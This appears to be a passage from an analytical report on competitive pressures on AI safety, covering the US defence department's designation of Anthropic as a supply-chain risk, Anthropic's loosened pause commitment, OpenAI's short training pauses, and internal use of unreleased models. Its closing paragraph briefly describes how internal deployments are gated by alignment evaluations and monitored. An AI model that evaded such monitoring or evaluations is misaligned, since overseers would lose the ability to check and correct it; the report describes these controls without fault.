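The US government can exclude American suppliers. In March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that normally applies to firms linked to foreign adversaries and that had reportedly never been publicly used against an American one. The two sides had fallen out because Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued in two courts. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend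 the designation while it considered the case, but a federal judge paused it with an injunction. The underlying lawsuit was still going on in July.

This was an unusual alignment tax for Anthropic. The restrictions did not affect Claude's performance, and the customer objected because it wanted to decide for itself how to use the product. Other buyers may have trusted the company more for refusing, as in the insurer example, but there is no good measure of how many.

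### Pause pledges and internal use

Competition discourages developers from holding back. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to commit it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that promise when Anthropic has no significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

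This roughly matches the race model's prediction for a leader whose rivals are close behind. Because several laboratories release strong models within weeks of one another, a promise that depends on a significant lead may seldom apply.

OpenAI's conduct since the summer is evidence against a simple race to the bottom. It paused training, shelved a flagship model and accepted slower releases while Anthropic was a close rival. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour before a model can advance. But these steps followed a serious incident, and the pauses were short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the latest halt in training as brief and notes that the new model came out days before Anthropic's stock market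 debut. It is still unknown whether OpenAI would accept a year's delay while a competitor pulled ahead.

A developer may also use a model internally while withholding it from customers. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when its own employees use the model for practical work), and external deployment. Anthropic says that before their release, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

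A laboratory meets most of the conditions for quick replacement described earlier, since one organisation decides and its staff can test much of the output. The benefits also feed back into the next model. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. That threshold is roughly equivalent to giving every researcher at the company a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI's wording leaves open whether an unreleased model met it earlier.

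Token shares and spending shares do not count developers' internal use of their own models, and customers' objections, insurers and courts have little influence on it. The main restraint is the developer's own rules. OpenAI, for example, now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before employees may use it, and it monitors all internal deployments that involve tools.
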